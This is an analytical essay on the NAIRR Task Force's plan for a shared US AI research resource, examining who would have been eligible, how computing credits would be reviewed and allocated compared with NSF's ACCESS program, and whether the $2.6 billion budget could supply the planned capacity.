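# Eligibility and resource allocation in the NAIRR Task Force's plan

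## Why Congress asked for a shared AI research resource, 2020–2022

The National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) is a shared supply of computing time, data, software and training for AI researchers and students in the United States. The NAIRR Task Force, a 12-member federal advisory committee, drew up the plan for it between June 2021 and January 2023. One co-chair came from the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, and the other from the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. The Task Force estimated the cost at $2.6 billion over six years in its plan, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), including $2.25 billion for the computers, data and other resources themselves. Even that budget would buy a limited amount of computing, so the Task Force also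 proposed rules on who could use the resource and how to divide it. These were recommendations, and Congress would have had to authorize and fund the NAIRR before they took effect.

### A shortage of computing outside a few institutions

Modern AI systems learn from examples, and the largest need huge collections of data and thousands of specialized processors running for weeks. Few universities own such equipment. The NAIRR Task Force wrote that access to computing and data had narrowed to large companies, rich universities and the national laboratories. It had gone further in its interim report of May 2022, writing that only the very largest private firms could still take part in some branches of AI.

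The Task Force linked several harms to this divide. Leading researchers were leaving universities for a small set of companies, which weakened the country's capacity to train new ones. Private investment in AI more than doubled between 2020 and 2021, to about $93.5 billion, while the number of new AI companies fell. Hispanic and Black people were underrepresented among new researchers, making up about 7 percent and 2 percent of US residents who received AI doctorates in 2020, compared with 18.9 percent and 13.6 percent of the population. The Task Force also worried about foreign competition because authors in China had overtaken those in the United States in citations of AI journal articles.

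The figures on doctorates and new companies are weak evidence of a computing shortage. Schooling and money affect a student's path to a doctorate years before access to computing does, and investors can have many reasons to back fewer firms. A simpler argument for a shared resource is that researchers without access to a large computer cannot test good ideas that require one.

### The charge from Congress

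Congress took up the problem in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which became law in January 2021 as part of the annual defense authorization act. Stanford University had lobbied for the bill that led to the Task Force, as it disclosed in *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021), a study from its Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI).

In the Act, Congress told NSF and the White House science office to appoint a task force, which would judge whether the NAIRR was feasible and advisable and then propose a roadmap, but it did not create the resource itself. Congress defined the NAIRR broadly in the U.S. Code, as a system that gives "researchers and students across scientific fields and disciplines" access to computing, along with AI-ready public datasets, educational tools and user support.

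That definition leaves eligibility largely open. It covers chemists who use AI as well as computer scientists, and undergraduates as well as professors. It also covers researchers who are engineers at large technology companies, since it doesn't mention employers. Nor does it mention nationality or how much computing anyone should receive. Congress listed nine subjects for the plan to cover, including security, privacy and a governance model that would "manage the allocation of resources". The nine did not include a list of eligible users, so the Task Force had to write its own.

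Under the U.S. Code (2020), Congress also required the committee to have four members from federal agencies, four from universities and four from private organizations. The academics were Julia Lane of New York University, Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Michael Norman of the University of California, San Diego, and Dan Stanzione, who directed the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The private members included Andrew Moore of Google Cloud and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI. Several members worked for organizations that could expect to supply or use the NAIRR, and they knew the subject because of that work.

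The Task Force held 11 public meetings, consulted 65 outside experts and twice asked the public for written comments. The first request, in 2021, drew 84 responses. The co-chairs had extended its deadline by a month, to October 1, because they wanted a broader range of views, Erwin Gianchandani, then the NSF co-chair, told the news site FedScoop. The second request, which went out with the interim report in May 2022, drew about two dozen responses. Eight people spoke at a public listening session that June, which was scheduled for two hours but ended after 55 minutes. Most of the public's comments therefore reached the Task Force before it had published anything specific to comment on.

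### How academics already obtained computing time

American academics were used to getting computing time without paying for it. NSF funds universities to buy and run supercomputers, and for about a decade XSEDE (the Extreme Science and Engineering Discovery Environment) distributed time on many of them. Its successor, ACCESS, took over in September 2022, while the Task Force was working on its final report. Under both programs, a researcher describes a project and estimates how much computing it needs. Reviewers judge the request. For large requests they are usually other scientists, who assess whether the work is sound and the estimate reasonable, a process called merit review. An approved project receives an allocation, a balance of computing time or storage that it draws down as its jobs run. The researcher cannot convert this balance into money for salaries or equipment.

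The NAIRR Task Force chose to build on this system. In its interim report, it cited XSEDE's arrangement with the centers that supplied its machines as a model for the NAIRR. The Task Force also found that many existing machines were oversubscribed or nearly full. Opening them to new AI users would only have lengthened the queue, so the plan called for new capacity as well.

### What the interim report proposed

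In May 2022, the Task Force described three kinds of user: people who advance AI itself, people who develop AI to solve problems in another field, such as medicine or the humanities, and students, from community colleges to graduate schools. A primary user would also have to be based in the United States and belong to an eligible organization. Eligible organizations included universities, colleges, non-profit organizations, federal agencies and federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). FFRDCs, such as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, work on long-term problems for the government but are managed by outside organizations.

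Startups and small businesses would qualify if they had won federal research money, chiefly through the Small Business Innovation Research (SBIR) or Small Business Technology Transfer (STTR) programs. SBIR pays small firms to develop new technology, and STTR does the same for small firms that work jointly with a university or another research institution. Researchers at other companies could get only limited access, for work in the public interest, and would have to publish the results.

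The NAIRR Task Force set out principles for allocating resources but gave almost no numbers. Anyone who wanted computing would submit a project for review, either to a federal funding agency or to the organization that managed the NAIRR. Researchers who already held federal grants could receive computing with little extra paperwork, and those without federal support could apply directly. Small first requests, called "startup" allocations, would get a rapid review. Where resources were scarce, applicants would compete on the merit of their research, and reviewers would also consider the goal of broadening participation. Some resources would be free and others would carry a fee. The Task Force also wanted part of the NAIRR reserved for research on whether AI systems are trustworthy, and it suggested a public leaderboard for users who contributed most to the community.

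Readers of the interim report could not tell how much computing to ask for, what it would cost or who would decide. In the report, the Task Force also wanted a proposal review for every user of computing, which was in tension with its aim of easy entry for beginners.

The final report kept the outline and added much of the missing detail. The Task Force made educators a separate user group and added state, local and tribal agencies to the eligible organizations. It turned the two ways of applying into formal tracks, one for federal agencies and one for the NAIRR's operator, and adopted credits as the unit for both. It eased the tension over review by requiring closer scrutiny of larger requests.

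### The objection to "democratizing" AI

Some outside commenters accepted that access was the problem and argued about who should have priority. Dakota Cary, in *Recommendations for the National AI Research Resource Task Force*, a comment from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, urged the task force to support developers underserved by the market and to support research regardless of its commercial promise.

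In its first request for comments, the government said the goal was to "democratize access to the cyberinfrastructure that fuels AI research and development" (Federal Register, 2021). Cyberinfrastructure means the computers, networks, data and software that research runs on. In a joint response of October 1, 2021, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society (2021), which study the social effects of AI, disputed the premise and asked the Task Force to recommend against shared infrastructure altogether.

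The institutes' main argument was that public money meant to offset the dominance of a few technology companies would instead increase it and make the companies harder to regulate. Only these companies had computing on the necessary scale, the institutes wrote, and the same companies provided the software tools that shape how people do AI research, so the NAIRR would almost certainly have to license both from them. As evidence, the institutes pointed to the project's own supporters, including John Etchemendy, a director of Stanford HAI, who had told the journal *Science* that it would be "a huge mistake" to build something like a supercomputer center because it would be obsolete within a few years. In FedScoop's *Researchers argue National AI Research Resource will entrench Big Tech*, Meredith Whittaker, who signed the comment for AI Now, called the NAIRR "a large subsidy going directly to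 Big Tech".

The AI Now Institute and Data & Society also objected to the plan's idea of AI research. Lawyers, historians, anthropologists and community groups had produced important work on how AI affects people, and much of that work needs no large computer. A program that hands out computing time therefore favors research that depends on it, however fairly the program treats applicants. The two institutes proposed spending the money on scholarships, fellowships for social researchers in federal agencies, and forums where affected communities could influence the design of AI systems. They also wanted the government to pause the project until it had resolved the privacy risks of opening up government data. If the NAIRR went ahead, they wanted reviewers with enough independence and authority to judge proposals and monitor how recipients used their access, because a company could later commercialize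 a model that academics had trained at public expense.

Google and IBM representatives replied that they would hold no monopoly if the NAIRR relied on several cloud providers, as FedScoop reported in *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*. Using several providers would address the danger of a single dominant supplier, but not the institutes' worry about a handful of suppliers acting as a group.

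Data & Society's founder, danah boyd, briefed the Task Force in December 2021, and Task Force members consulted Kate Crawford of AI Now. But the interim report listed the institutes' comment in an appendix and did not discuss their argument. The Task Force came closest to answering it in the design of the NAIRR. It proposed a mix of commercial cloud services and machines at universities and government laboratories, and suggested using the university and government machines for the largest single computing jobs. It also included the study of AI's social dimensions in its final definition of AI research and added an ethics board to advise on the use of the resource.

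This meets part of the objection. The institutes' claim that there was "no plausible path" to a resource independent of the industry's platforms was too strong, since university centers and national laboratories already ran large machines for open research. But the plan kept commercial cloud computing, and some of the money would have gone to the companies the institutes had in mind. The Task Force also used "democratize" to mean letting more people do AI research, while the institutes meant giving the public a say in whether and how anyone builds AI, which no rule for allocating computing time can do. Sarah Myers West, another signatory, told Marketplace that she was still skeptical in the spring of 2024, after NSF had begun a trial version of the NAIRR (*Who benefits from a national AI program?*, 2024).

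### Who would run it

In May 2022 the Task Force had not decided who should manage the resource. It was considering a multi-agency office, a university, a consortium, and a federally funded research and development center (FFRDC). At its October meeting, it was still discussing which agency should be the NAIRR's administrative home, according to the White House's *Readout of the Tenth Meeting of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2022).

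In the final report, a majority of the NAIRR Task Force chose NSF as that home, to fund and oversee the core operations. A Steering Committee of senior officials from several agencies would set the strategy and select the resources, because Task Force members feared that a single agency would neglect researchers whom other agencies support. An Operating Entity, independent of the government, would manage the NAIRR's daily operations and handle most requests for computing time. Separate resource providers, such as universities, FFRDCs and cloud companies, would own and run the computers.

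## Who could use the resource under the January 2023 report

To use the NAIRR, a person would have had to be a researcher, educator or student, and to work for or study at one of several kinds of US organization. The NAIRR Task Force described the eligible organizations in four places in its final report, and the descriptions differ, so some people would be eligible under one but not another.

### Researchers, educators and students

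Researchers could use the resource to work on AI itself, on its effects on society or on its uses in other fields. The NAIRR Task Force added that people in other fields should also be "furthering AI itself". Read strictly, this would exclude a biologist who only runs an existing model on new data. The Task Force probably did not intend that, since the draft law in Appendix J of its report defines a researcher simply as "a person who conducts research".

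Educators could use the NAIRR for classroom demonstrations and homework. Students included people retraining for AI work as well as those at community colleges and universities. Under the draft law, anyone enrolled in even one class at a college or university would count as a student. That definition applies only to institutions of higher education, so someone retraining through a private company's coding course would need some other affiliation.

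In its 2021 study, Stanford HAI had recommended starting with a much narrower group, the principal investigators whom universities certify to lead large projects. Students would mainly have gained access by working for these investigators, because serving the country's nearly 20 million college students directly would be hard to administer. Stanford HAI acknowledged that principal investigators may be less diverse than researchers in general. It also noted that just under 60,000 of more than 200,000 academic researchers in 2013 were not full-time faculty and might not qualify to lead a project.

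The Task Force made all these people eligible in their own right, but it planned for only about 150,000 users once the NAIRR reached full capacity, fewer than one for every hundred college students. Most eligible people could not have used it at the same time, so the rules for dividing computing time mattered as much as the rules for eligibility.

### Four versions of the affiliation rule

| Part of the report | Location | Eligible organizations | Condition for small companies |
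|---|---|---|---|
| Executive summary | In the US, or affiliated with a US organization | Academic institutions, non-profits, startups and small businesses | None stated |
| Chapter 2 | In the US and affiliated with a US organization | Academic institutions, non-profits, federal agencies, FFRDCs, state, local and Tribal agencies, small businesses | A grant from SBIR, STTR or a similar federal program |
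| Chapter 3 | In the US and at a listed organization | As in chapter 2, without state, local and Tribal agencies | SBIR or STTR funding |
| Draft law, section 5605(a)(1) | Person and organization both in the US | As in chapter 3, plus consortia of eligible organizations and any category added later | Funding from any executive-branch agency |

A professor from a US university who is spending a year in Paris and an independent researcher in Ohio would both be eligible under the executive summary's "or", but not under chapter 2's "and". The stricter reading is better because it matches chapter 3 and the draft law. The NAIRR Task Force described the draft law as its "best efforts to capture its recommendations in legislative text".

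It is less clear whether the Task Force wanted state, local and Tribal agencies to use the resource. The list in chapter 3 begins "As described in Chapter 2", which suggests that the Task Force was shortening the earlier list and had not changed its mind. It also named these agencies as users when it presented the report at its January 2023 meeting, according to Nextgov's *AI Research Task Force Votes to Send Final Report to Congress, President*. But elsewhere in chapter 2, it gave state and Tribal governments a smaller role, as suppliers of data and beneficiaries of other people's research.

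If Congress had passed the draft as written, a data scientist at a state health department would not have been eligible. But the draft would have let the directors of NSF and the National AI Initiative Office, a White House office that coordinates federal work on AI, jointly admit a new category of organization without another act of Congress. They would first have had to consult the Steering Committee, the advisory boards and the public.

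### Citizenship and sanctions

No version of the rule restricts eligibility by citizenship, so a graduate student from India at a US university would have qualified on the same terms as an American classmate.

The NAIRR Task Force wrote that the Operating Entity must not give access to embargoed or sanctioned countries, institutions, organizations or persons, and that it must comply with export controls. This ban on access appears in a passage on international collaboration, not in the draft law's eligibility section. Eligible users could also have faced stricter conditions later. Government-owned computers would have kept their own approval procedures, and only vetted researchers could have worked with sensitive data. Every user would have had to complete annual training on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties.

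### The rules for companies

The final report kept the interim report's rule that a small company needed federal money to qualify. Chapter 2 said the company should have a grant from a federal small-business program to advance AI research. Under the draft law, funding from any executive-branch agency would have been enough, even if it was not for AI. Read literally, the draft would have let a startup that once won a federal grant to design batteries use the NAIRR years later.

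The Task Force's draft law would also have waived a rule that can keep startups backed by venture capital from counting as small businesses. Under section 121.103 of title 13 of the Code of Federal Regulations, the Small Business Administration counts companies under common control together when it measures a company's size. If an investment fund controls a ten-person startup, the agency may add the employees of the fund's other companies and find the startup too large. The waiver would have changed only how the government measured size, so the startup would still have needed federal funding.

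Researchers at other companies would have had only limited access, for work in the public interest. The Task Force did not say how much computing this meant or who would decide what served the public. It also left this kind of access out of the draft law, under which people outside the eligible groups could have gained access only by paying. Under Chapter 5, companies could also contribute software, data, models or computing in exchange for access, and the Task Force attached no public-interest condition to such deals. A company with something to trade might have faced fewer conditions than one of its researchers who asked for a small amount of free computing time.

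In the Task Force's report, the limit applies to private researchers outside small businesses with federal funding. In Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023), however, Russell Wald, the institute's policy director, said that it applied to those businesses.

### The case for academics only

Stanford HAI wanted to keep companies out at first. In its 2021 study, it argued that the shortage of computing hindered long-term, noncommercial research and that commercial development did not face the same obstacles. It also doubted that the NAIRR could set a workable rule for which companies qualified, because the United States had more than 31 million small businesses, with over 627,000 opening each year, and a large firm might set up a subsidiary just to qualify.

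After the interim report, Ho, King and colleagues (2022) asked the Task Force to admit only researchers at US colleges and universities for the first three years, in *Recommendations on Implementing Initial Findings and Recommendations of the National Artificial Intelligence*. They warned that the NAIRR might not be able to judge which private research was in the public interest, and suggested that other agencies could instead offer small businesses subsidized loans to buy computing. They considered non-profit organizations, federal agencies and FFRDCs more reasonable additions than companies.

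The Task Force did not adopt the three-year delay, but its final report also gave academic research priority in the division of computing time. Lynne Parker, then a co-chair, had described the resource in May 2022 as "primarily" for academia, according to FedScoop.

The federal-funding condition also addresses much of the concern about how many businesses could qualify. Ho and colleagues put SBIR and STTR awards at 5,000 to 7,000 a year across all subjects, a tiny number compared with 31 million businesses. The Operating Entity could check for an award without deciding whether a startup's programmers counted as researchers. A subsidiary created to get around the rules would have needed its own federal funding.

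Two of the institute's objections still apply. The Task Force never defined the public interest, so the Operating Entity would have had to make the judgments that Ho and colleagues thought it could not make. The waiver for startups might also have made gaming easier, because it would set aside the rule that counts a subsidiary together with its parent. The Small Business Act would still have offered some protection, since it separately requires a small business to be independently owned and operated.

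### The case for startups

Engine, a non-profit group that advocates for startups, asked in its *RFI Response* (2021) for access to be extended to commercial use. It wrote that the average startup at the seed stage, its first formal round of investment, had about $55,000 a month to work with, too little for much AI research. As evidence of what Congress wanted, Engine quoted Representative Anna Eshoo, a sponsor of the NAIRR legislation, who had told the House that the resource would help "American universities and companies". Stanford HAI had read the same legislation as centered on academic research, and the legal definition is broad enough to allow either reading.

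In its June 2022 comment, published in OSTP and NSF's *Request for Information (RFI) on Implementing the Initial Findings and Recommendations* (2022), Engine argued that the interim report's grant condition would shut out many of the startups the NAIRR was meant to help. Federal grants take a long time to win, and founders without academic contacts may struggle to get them. Companies led by women received only 13.3 percent of SBIR grants from 2011 to 2018. Engine also pointed to BeeHero, a startup that had told the Task Force in 2021 that it would benefit from the NAIRR but did not appear to hold a federal grant.

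Engine suggested that the NAIRR vet incubators, accelerators and similar organizations, which would then vouch for startups they knew. Alternatively, the NAIRR could run its own quick vetting process.

The complaint about speed is convincing, because a startup may run out of money before an agency decides on its grant. The figure on women is weaker evidence, because Engine gave no comparable figure for the startups that accelerators choose, and its alternative might have been no more representative.

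The NAIRR Task Force kept the condition and adopted neither proposal. In the draft law, it loosened the condition somewhat by accepting funding from any executive-branch agency and adding the waiver for venture-backed firms. It also proposed to exempt small businesses with SBIR or STTR support from the expectation that users release their software as open source. But the Operating Entity would have published every project's research questions and methods, which a startup might not want its competitors to see.

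Under the Task Force's rule, a startup with a small federal grant and $50 million from investors would qualify, while a poorer one without a grant would not. A grant shows that an agency thought the company's research worth paying for, but not that the company lacks computing. The rule is therefore a reasonable way to choose companies if the aim is to support publicly valuable research, but a poor one if the aim is to help companies that cannot afford computing.

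### What under-resourced institutions would get

The NAIRR Task Force wrote that the allocation process should put academic research first, "with particular attention to underserved communities", but did not define "underserved". In chapter 2, it wrote that the NAIRR would be especially valuable to institutions that had received little federal support for AI research or computing. It linked this to recent legislation to strengthen research at historically Black colleges and universities and at minority-serving institutions, a group of federal categories that includes Hispanic-serving institutions and Tribal colleges.

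The Task Force set no quota for these institutions, reserved no share of computing time for them and gave them no extra points in review. Under its plan, the Operating Entity's leaders would have held back 5 to 10 percent of resources for emergencies and unusual needs.

For under-resourced institutions, the plan relied on outreach, training and a review process meant to treat underrepresented groups fairly. It also relied on an outside evaluator, who would have reported each year on the NAIRR's performance, using indicators that covered users' demographics and types of institution. Agencies could also have run separate programs, with their own funding from Congress, to bring new people into AI research.

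This amounts to a priority for academics as a group, although the Task Force left the Operating Entity to work out how to apply it. Priority for under-resourced colleges is only a goal. If a Tribal college and a wealthy university had submitted equally good proposals for the last block of computing time, no rule in the plan would have favored the college. The evaluator might have noticed a pattern of such decisions a year later, but the Task Force specified no consequence for that pattern. By contrast, a computing center that kept missing its targets would have faced probation and then removal from the NAIRR.

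Other parts of the plan would have helped institutions that were already well equipped. A public university could have added its own computing cluster to the NAIRR in exchange for more computing time for its researchers, which a college without a cluster could not do. Federal agencies would have given out some computing time along with research grants, so colleges with few grants would have received less of it. Small colleges would probably have gained most from the simple application for small amounts of computing, which did not require them to compete before a panel of scientists.

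### Five applicants

A community-college student taking only one class would have qualified under every version of the rule. The NAIRR Task Force planned to use a short form to check applicants' enrollment for small requests, which suggests that students could have applied by themselves. According to Stanford HAI, students using XSEDE, the older NSF program, needed a researcher or teacher to share an allocation with them.

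**A professor at a Tribal college** would also have qualified under every version, because a Tribal college is an academic institution and the professor's eligibility would not have depended on the disputed category of Tribal agencies. The professor could have applied as a teacher or as a researcher. A large request would have gone to national peer review, where applicants had to describe their project's funding. This could have put a professor without a grant at a disadvantage, with no formal preference to offset it.

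A venture-backed startup without a federal grant might have counted as a small business under the waiver, but it would not have met the funding condition. Joining a consortium would not have helped, because every member already had to be eligible. The startup could have requested limited access for public-interest research, although the Task Force's only example of such users was private researchers outside small businesses. Its other options were to win federal funding or pay for access.

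**A researcher at a large technology company** would have had limited access under chapter 3, for example to test whether AI systems discriminate, and only paid access under the draft law. But some researchers hold two jobs. Solon Barocas, who briefed the Task Force on privacy and civil rights, worked at Microsoft Research and was an adjunct professor at Cornell University. The Task Force did not say which job would count, but on a plain reading the university post would have been enough.

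An unaffiliated researcher living in the United States would have qualified only under the executive summary's wording, which joined the eligibility criteria with "or". Under the stricter versions, this person could have sought limited access for work in the public interest, paid for access, or browsed the public catalogs of datasets and teaching materials, which required no account. The draft law would also have let the researcher enroll in one college class and apply as a student.

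## How computing time would be requested, reviewed and priced

An eligible researcher, teacher or student could have asked for computing time through a federal agency or through the Operating Entity. Both would have awarded credits, which users could exchange for computing time, data access or other services. The NAIRR Task Force wanted the exchange rates to reflect costs, so an hour on a more expensive machine would have used more credits. Downloading data or models from a repository would have used none.

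If rates follow costs, a new machine that is cheap to run but popular keeps a low price in credits, and its queue grows. The Operating Entity would therefore have had to control demand mainly by limiting the number of credits it gave out.

### Credits from federal agencies

In the agency-driven track, each participating agency would have had a capped supply of credits and chosen who received them. An agency could have attached credits to its research grants, so that a biologist with a National Institutes of Health grant got money and computing time in one award. It could also have run a separate competition for credits. An agency without the staff or expertise for that could have sent its researchers to the Operating Entity's reviewers.

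The NAIRR Task Force suggested basing the caps on factors such as an agency's support for AI research, its contributions to the NAIRR and the number of requests it received. Counting research spending and contributions would have favored agencies that already invest heavily in AI. Only NSF and the Departments of Defense, Energy, and Health and Human Services reported spending more than $200 million each on AI research in fiscal year 2022. Counting requests would have helped a small agency with many interested researchers, but also given every agency a reason to encourage more requests.

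The Task Force did not weight these factors or say what total share of the credits the agencies would control. It left the Operating Entity to regularly review the split between the two tracks, with guidance from the Steering Committee and the federal office that would oversee the NAIRR.

### Requests to the Operating Entity

In the peer-review track, a newcomer would usually have begun with a startup request. The term, which earlier NSF programs also used, does not refer to startup companies. According to Jetstream2, a research cloud that NSF funds, those programs gave startup allocations to newcomers and to groups with modest needs, who could renew every year without review by the allocations committee.

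Under the NAIRR Task Force's plan, an applicant would fill in a simple form confirming enrollment or eligibility and describing the project. The Operating Entity's staff would reply in less than two weeks. If they approved the request, the applicant would receive about $1,000 worth of computing or storage, which the Task Force considered suitable for one class for a semester. The allocation would typically last a year, after which the user could renew it.

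An applicant with a significant research project would have submitted a research request, with a proposal describing the work, its funding and the computing it needed. Panels of other researchers would have met every quarter to judge these proposals. They could have accepted a request, rejected it, reduced the amount requested or sent the applicant to a different NAIRR machine. The Operating Entity would have capped the size and length of research allocations according to the capacity available, but the Task Force did not propose a figure.

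Users could have bought computing time beyond their free allocation, and people who did not qualify for free access could have bought it too. The Operating Entity would have sold time only if it had enough capacity, so purchases might have been unavailable when demand was highest. Section 5605(e) of the Task Force's draft law would have required any fee schedule to include a free tier and allowed cost-based charges for use beyond that tier. The size of the free tier would have depended on congressional funding, expected costs and expected demand. Fees could also have differed by type of user, so the Operating Entity could have charged a small company more than a college.

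The Task Force recognized that AI workloads are extremely hard to estimate. Users who ran short of computing time could have asked for a supplement, an advance or a transfer from another account, if they justified the request. The Task Force set no limit on these additions. A group could have started with a $1,000 request and tried to enlarge it step by step without panel review, unless the Operating Entity prevented this.

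The Operating Entity's leaders would have held back 5 to 10 percent of resources for needs such as COVID-19 research. At the planned opening capacity of about 50 million hours, this reserve would have been 2.5 to 5 million hours. The Task Force also suggested preferential access for researchers who curate data or share code. This would have rewarded past service, but it could have put those researchers ahead of others with better proposals.

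### Comparison with ACCESS

The NAIRR Task Force's basic rule for the peer-review track was that "as the size of the request grows larger, the bar for review increases". Section 5605(a)(2) of the draft law would have based the level of review on the value or type of the resources, so a small request for sensitive data could also have been reviewed closely. ACCESS, NSF's existing program, also reviews larger requests more closely, but with more levels of review.

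| Request | Limit | What the applicant submits | Who reviews it | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR startup | About $1,000 | Short form with project description | Operating Entity staff | Under two weeks |
| NAIRR research | Cap left to the Operating Entity | Full proposal | Peer reviewers | Quarterly panels |
| ACCESS Explore | 400,000 credits | Abstract | Computing centers | Usually within two weeks |
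| ACCESS Discover | 1,500,000 credits | One page | Computing centers | Usually within two weeks |
| ACCESS Accelerate | 3,000,000 credits | Three to five pages | Review committee members and computing centers | Usually within two weeks |
| ACCESS Maximize | No program-wide limit | Ten pages | Review committee and computing centers | Twice a year |

ACCESS's *Project Types* lists the sizes, and a January workshop presentation (ACCESS, 2026) describes the reviewers. According to ACCESS's *Credit Exchange and Calculator*, one credit is worth about an hour on a single processor core or a gigabyte of storage. An hour on a graphics processing unit (GPU), the kind of chip that does most of the calculations in modern AI, takes more credits. Researchers get half their credits at the start and the rest after a progress report. They then exchange credits for time on a particular machine, and the center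 that runs it can refuse if the project is unsuitable or the machine is too busy.

The main practical difference is that ACCESS has middle steps. A research group that needed $5,000 worth of computing would have exceeded the NAIRR's startup limit and had to write a full proposal for a quarterly panel. Under ACCESS, a group with modest needs writes one page and usually has an answer in two weeks. The Operating Entity could have added similar steps, since the Task Force asked it to set up multiple allocation processes.

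ACCESS also has more detailed rules for reviewers. It asks them whether the methods suit the research question, whether the planned computations are necessary and sufficient, whether the project will use the machines efficiently, and whether the request matches the grants that support it. Reviewers do not judge a project's scientific merit again if it already has a grant that passed merit review. The Task Force wanted NAIRR applicants to describe their funding but did not say whether a grant would spare them a second scientific review.

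When the largest requests far exceed the time available, ACCESS uses a formula that cuts big allocations more than small ones and gives priority to projects with NSF funding. Applicants can appeal a reduced award within four weeks. ACCESS also bars transfers of credits between projects. Its *Prepare Requests* caps the total credits for any one grant at the Accelerate limit, and researchers who need more must apply for Maximize. The Task Force left such details to the Operating Entity.

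The Task Force set no minimum level of study for project leaders, so the NAIRR would have been more open than ACCESS in this respect. ACCESS requires project leaders to be at least graduate students, though undergraduates may join a project. Graduate students can lead only the two smallest types of project, with guidance from an adviser. Under the Task Force's plan, the $1,000 limit would have kept beginners from wasting much computing on a first request.

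The NAIRR's process was only partly modeled on NSF practice. The NAIRR Task Force told the Operating Entity to reuse the review processes of federal research agencies "when possible", and it cited ACCESS as a source of good practice for the open part of the NAIRR. The small first request, the peer panels and the credits all resemble features of NSF's programs. But the Task Force did not prescribe NSF's criteria for judging proposals, which are intellectual merit and broader impacts. It also let agencies make awards in their own way, so the Department of Energy, for example, could have applied its own standards to its share of credits.

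ACCESS may change soon. The agenda for a February 2026 meeting of the organizations that supply its machines included what happens if the project ends without a successor (ACCESS, *RP Forum Meeting*, 2026). In March, ACCESS (2026) was planning a workshop on preparing for a possible transition in April 2027.

### Security zones and conditions of use

A project's security zone would have depended on its data, not on the size of its request. The NAIRR Task Force proposed at least two zones: NAIRR-Open for open research and NAIRR-Secure for legally protected data, such as medical records. A doctoral student who needed a few hours of computing to study patient records would have had to use NAIRR-Secure, while a team training a huge model on public text could have worked in NAIRR-Open after a demanding peer review.

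NAIRR-Open would have given users a single login for all its machines. In NAIRR-Secure, a specialized provider would have monitored security and enforced a common set of controls. Its users would have needed approval for themselves and their projects, and would have had to sign security agreements. Researchers who wanted confidential federal statistics would also have applied through the government's existing process. The Task Force expected NAIRR-Secure to take longer to build, so the first users would probably have had only open data.

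Users in both zones would have had to complete the annual training, although the Task Force suggested lighter requirements for a short classroom exercise. Section 5605(b) of the draft law would also have required audits of research on the NAIRR and a review of applications for privacy, ethics, civil rights, safety and the trustworthiness of the resulting AI systems. It has no exemption for small requests. The Task Force did not explain how this review would fit into a two-week staff check, or whether a project that failed the review could proceed with changes.

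Under the draft law, the Operating Entity would have updated its public list of projects at least every three months. Each entry would have described the project's research questions, methods, data and expected results, and named every researcher or student involved. Read literally, this would have required publishing the name of every undergraduate in a class that used the resource. ACCESS publishes only the project leader's name and institution and the project's title, abstract and award.

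### How far the computing would stretch

The NAIRR Task Force measured capacity in node-hours. A node is a single computer within a larger system, and the Task Force assumed four GPUs per node. It wanted 48 to 60 million node-hours when the NAIRR opened, enough to give 50,000 users 1,000 hours each, or to give 25,000 users 1,000 hours each and let up to 40 teams a year work on problems the size of GPT-3. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, is a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

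The Task Force did not publish the amount for each of the 40 teams, but it can be estimated. If the total were 50 million node-hours, 25,000 ordinary users would take half, leaving each team 625,000 node-hours, or 2.5 million GPU-hours. Each team's share would be 575,000 node-hours if the total were 48 million, and 875,000 if it were 60 million. A project of 625,000 node-hours would use as much computing as 625 ordinary users and keep nearly 870 nodes busy for a month.

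The cap on research requests would therefore have been one of the Operating Entity's most important decisions. A cap well below 600,000 node-hours would have ruled out work on the scale of GPT-3, while a higher one would have let 40 teams use as much computing time as 25,000 people. The Task Force also wanted at least one machine that could train models with a trillion parameters, almost six times as many as GPT-3, but it did not estimate how many projects of that size the NAIRR could support.

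The Task Force planned for the NAIRR, at full capacity, to provide 140 to 180 million node-hours and serve either 150,000 users or 75,000 users and up to 120 large projects. In one passage, it expected to reach full capacity near the end of the second year. This conflicts with its plan to fund about a third of the resources in the first round and hold later rounds every other year, which would have taken longer. Users could have faced tight limits for several years while the rest of the machines arrived.

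An analysis for the Task Force found that 404,858 researchers at US institutions had published at least one AI-related paper between 2016 and 2021. The NAIRR's opening target of 50,000 users equals about 12 percent of that number and is more than three times the 14,619 researchers who had published five or more such papers. The comparison is rough because the 50,000 would have included students, many of whom had never published.

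The Task Force planned far more capacity than the trial that began in 2024 provided. *The NAIRR Pilot*, from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), estimates that projects in the trial had about 3.3 million GPU- or node-hours. That is at most 7 percent of the plan's opening target. NSF counts more than 600 research projects and 6,000 students supported since the trial began.

Evidence from other programs is mixed on how severe the competition would have been. In the Maximize round that closed in September 2024, ACCESS awarded more than 4 million GPU-hours to 90 projects. The average project received 90 percent of what it had requested, and the program still had computing time left to award. Demand is much heavier for INCITE, a Department of Energy program for very large computations. In its latest round, researchers requested more than 141 million node-hours in 143 proposals,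 according to OLCF (2026), the Oak Ridge computing center that supplies one of the machines. Nodes differ between systems, but the total requested was more than twice the NAIRR's planned opening capacity.

### Testing the $2.6 billion budget

Under the NAIRR Task Force's $2.6 billion budget, resource providers would have received $375 million a year for six years. The Operating Entity would have received $370 million in total and the outside evaluator $30 million. At full capacity, 150,000 users with 1,000 node-hours each would use 150 million node-hours. Dividing $375 million by those hours gives $2.50 per node-hour, or about 63 cents per GPU-hour. Less than that would have been available for computing, because the $375 million also had to cover data, software and training materials.

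That was far below commercial prices. When the Task Force published its report, Amazon Web Services charged about $33 an hour for a machine with eight A100 GPUs, a leading AI chip of the time, so four would have cost over $16 an hour. Amazon cut the price by about a third in June 2025, to roughly $11 for four. These are hourly list prices, and the Task Force planned to negotiate discounts. It also planned to rely partly on machines at universities and government laboratories, which can be cheaper if they are heavily used.

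Even so, publicly owned machines would have needed to be very cheap. Supplying 150 million node-hours a year takes about 17,100 nodes running day and night, with no allowance for idle time or repairs. The Task Force expected 45 percent of a typical six-year award to go to equipment and the rest to operations. If the whole $2.25 billion went to computing, there would be about $59,000 to buy each four-GPU node, including its share of the network and storage.

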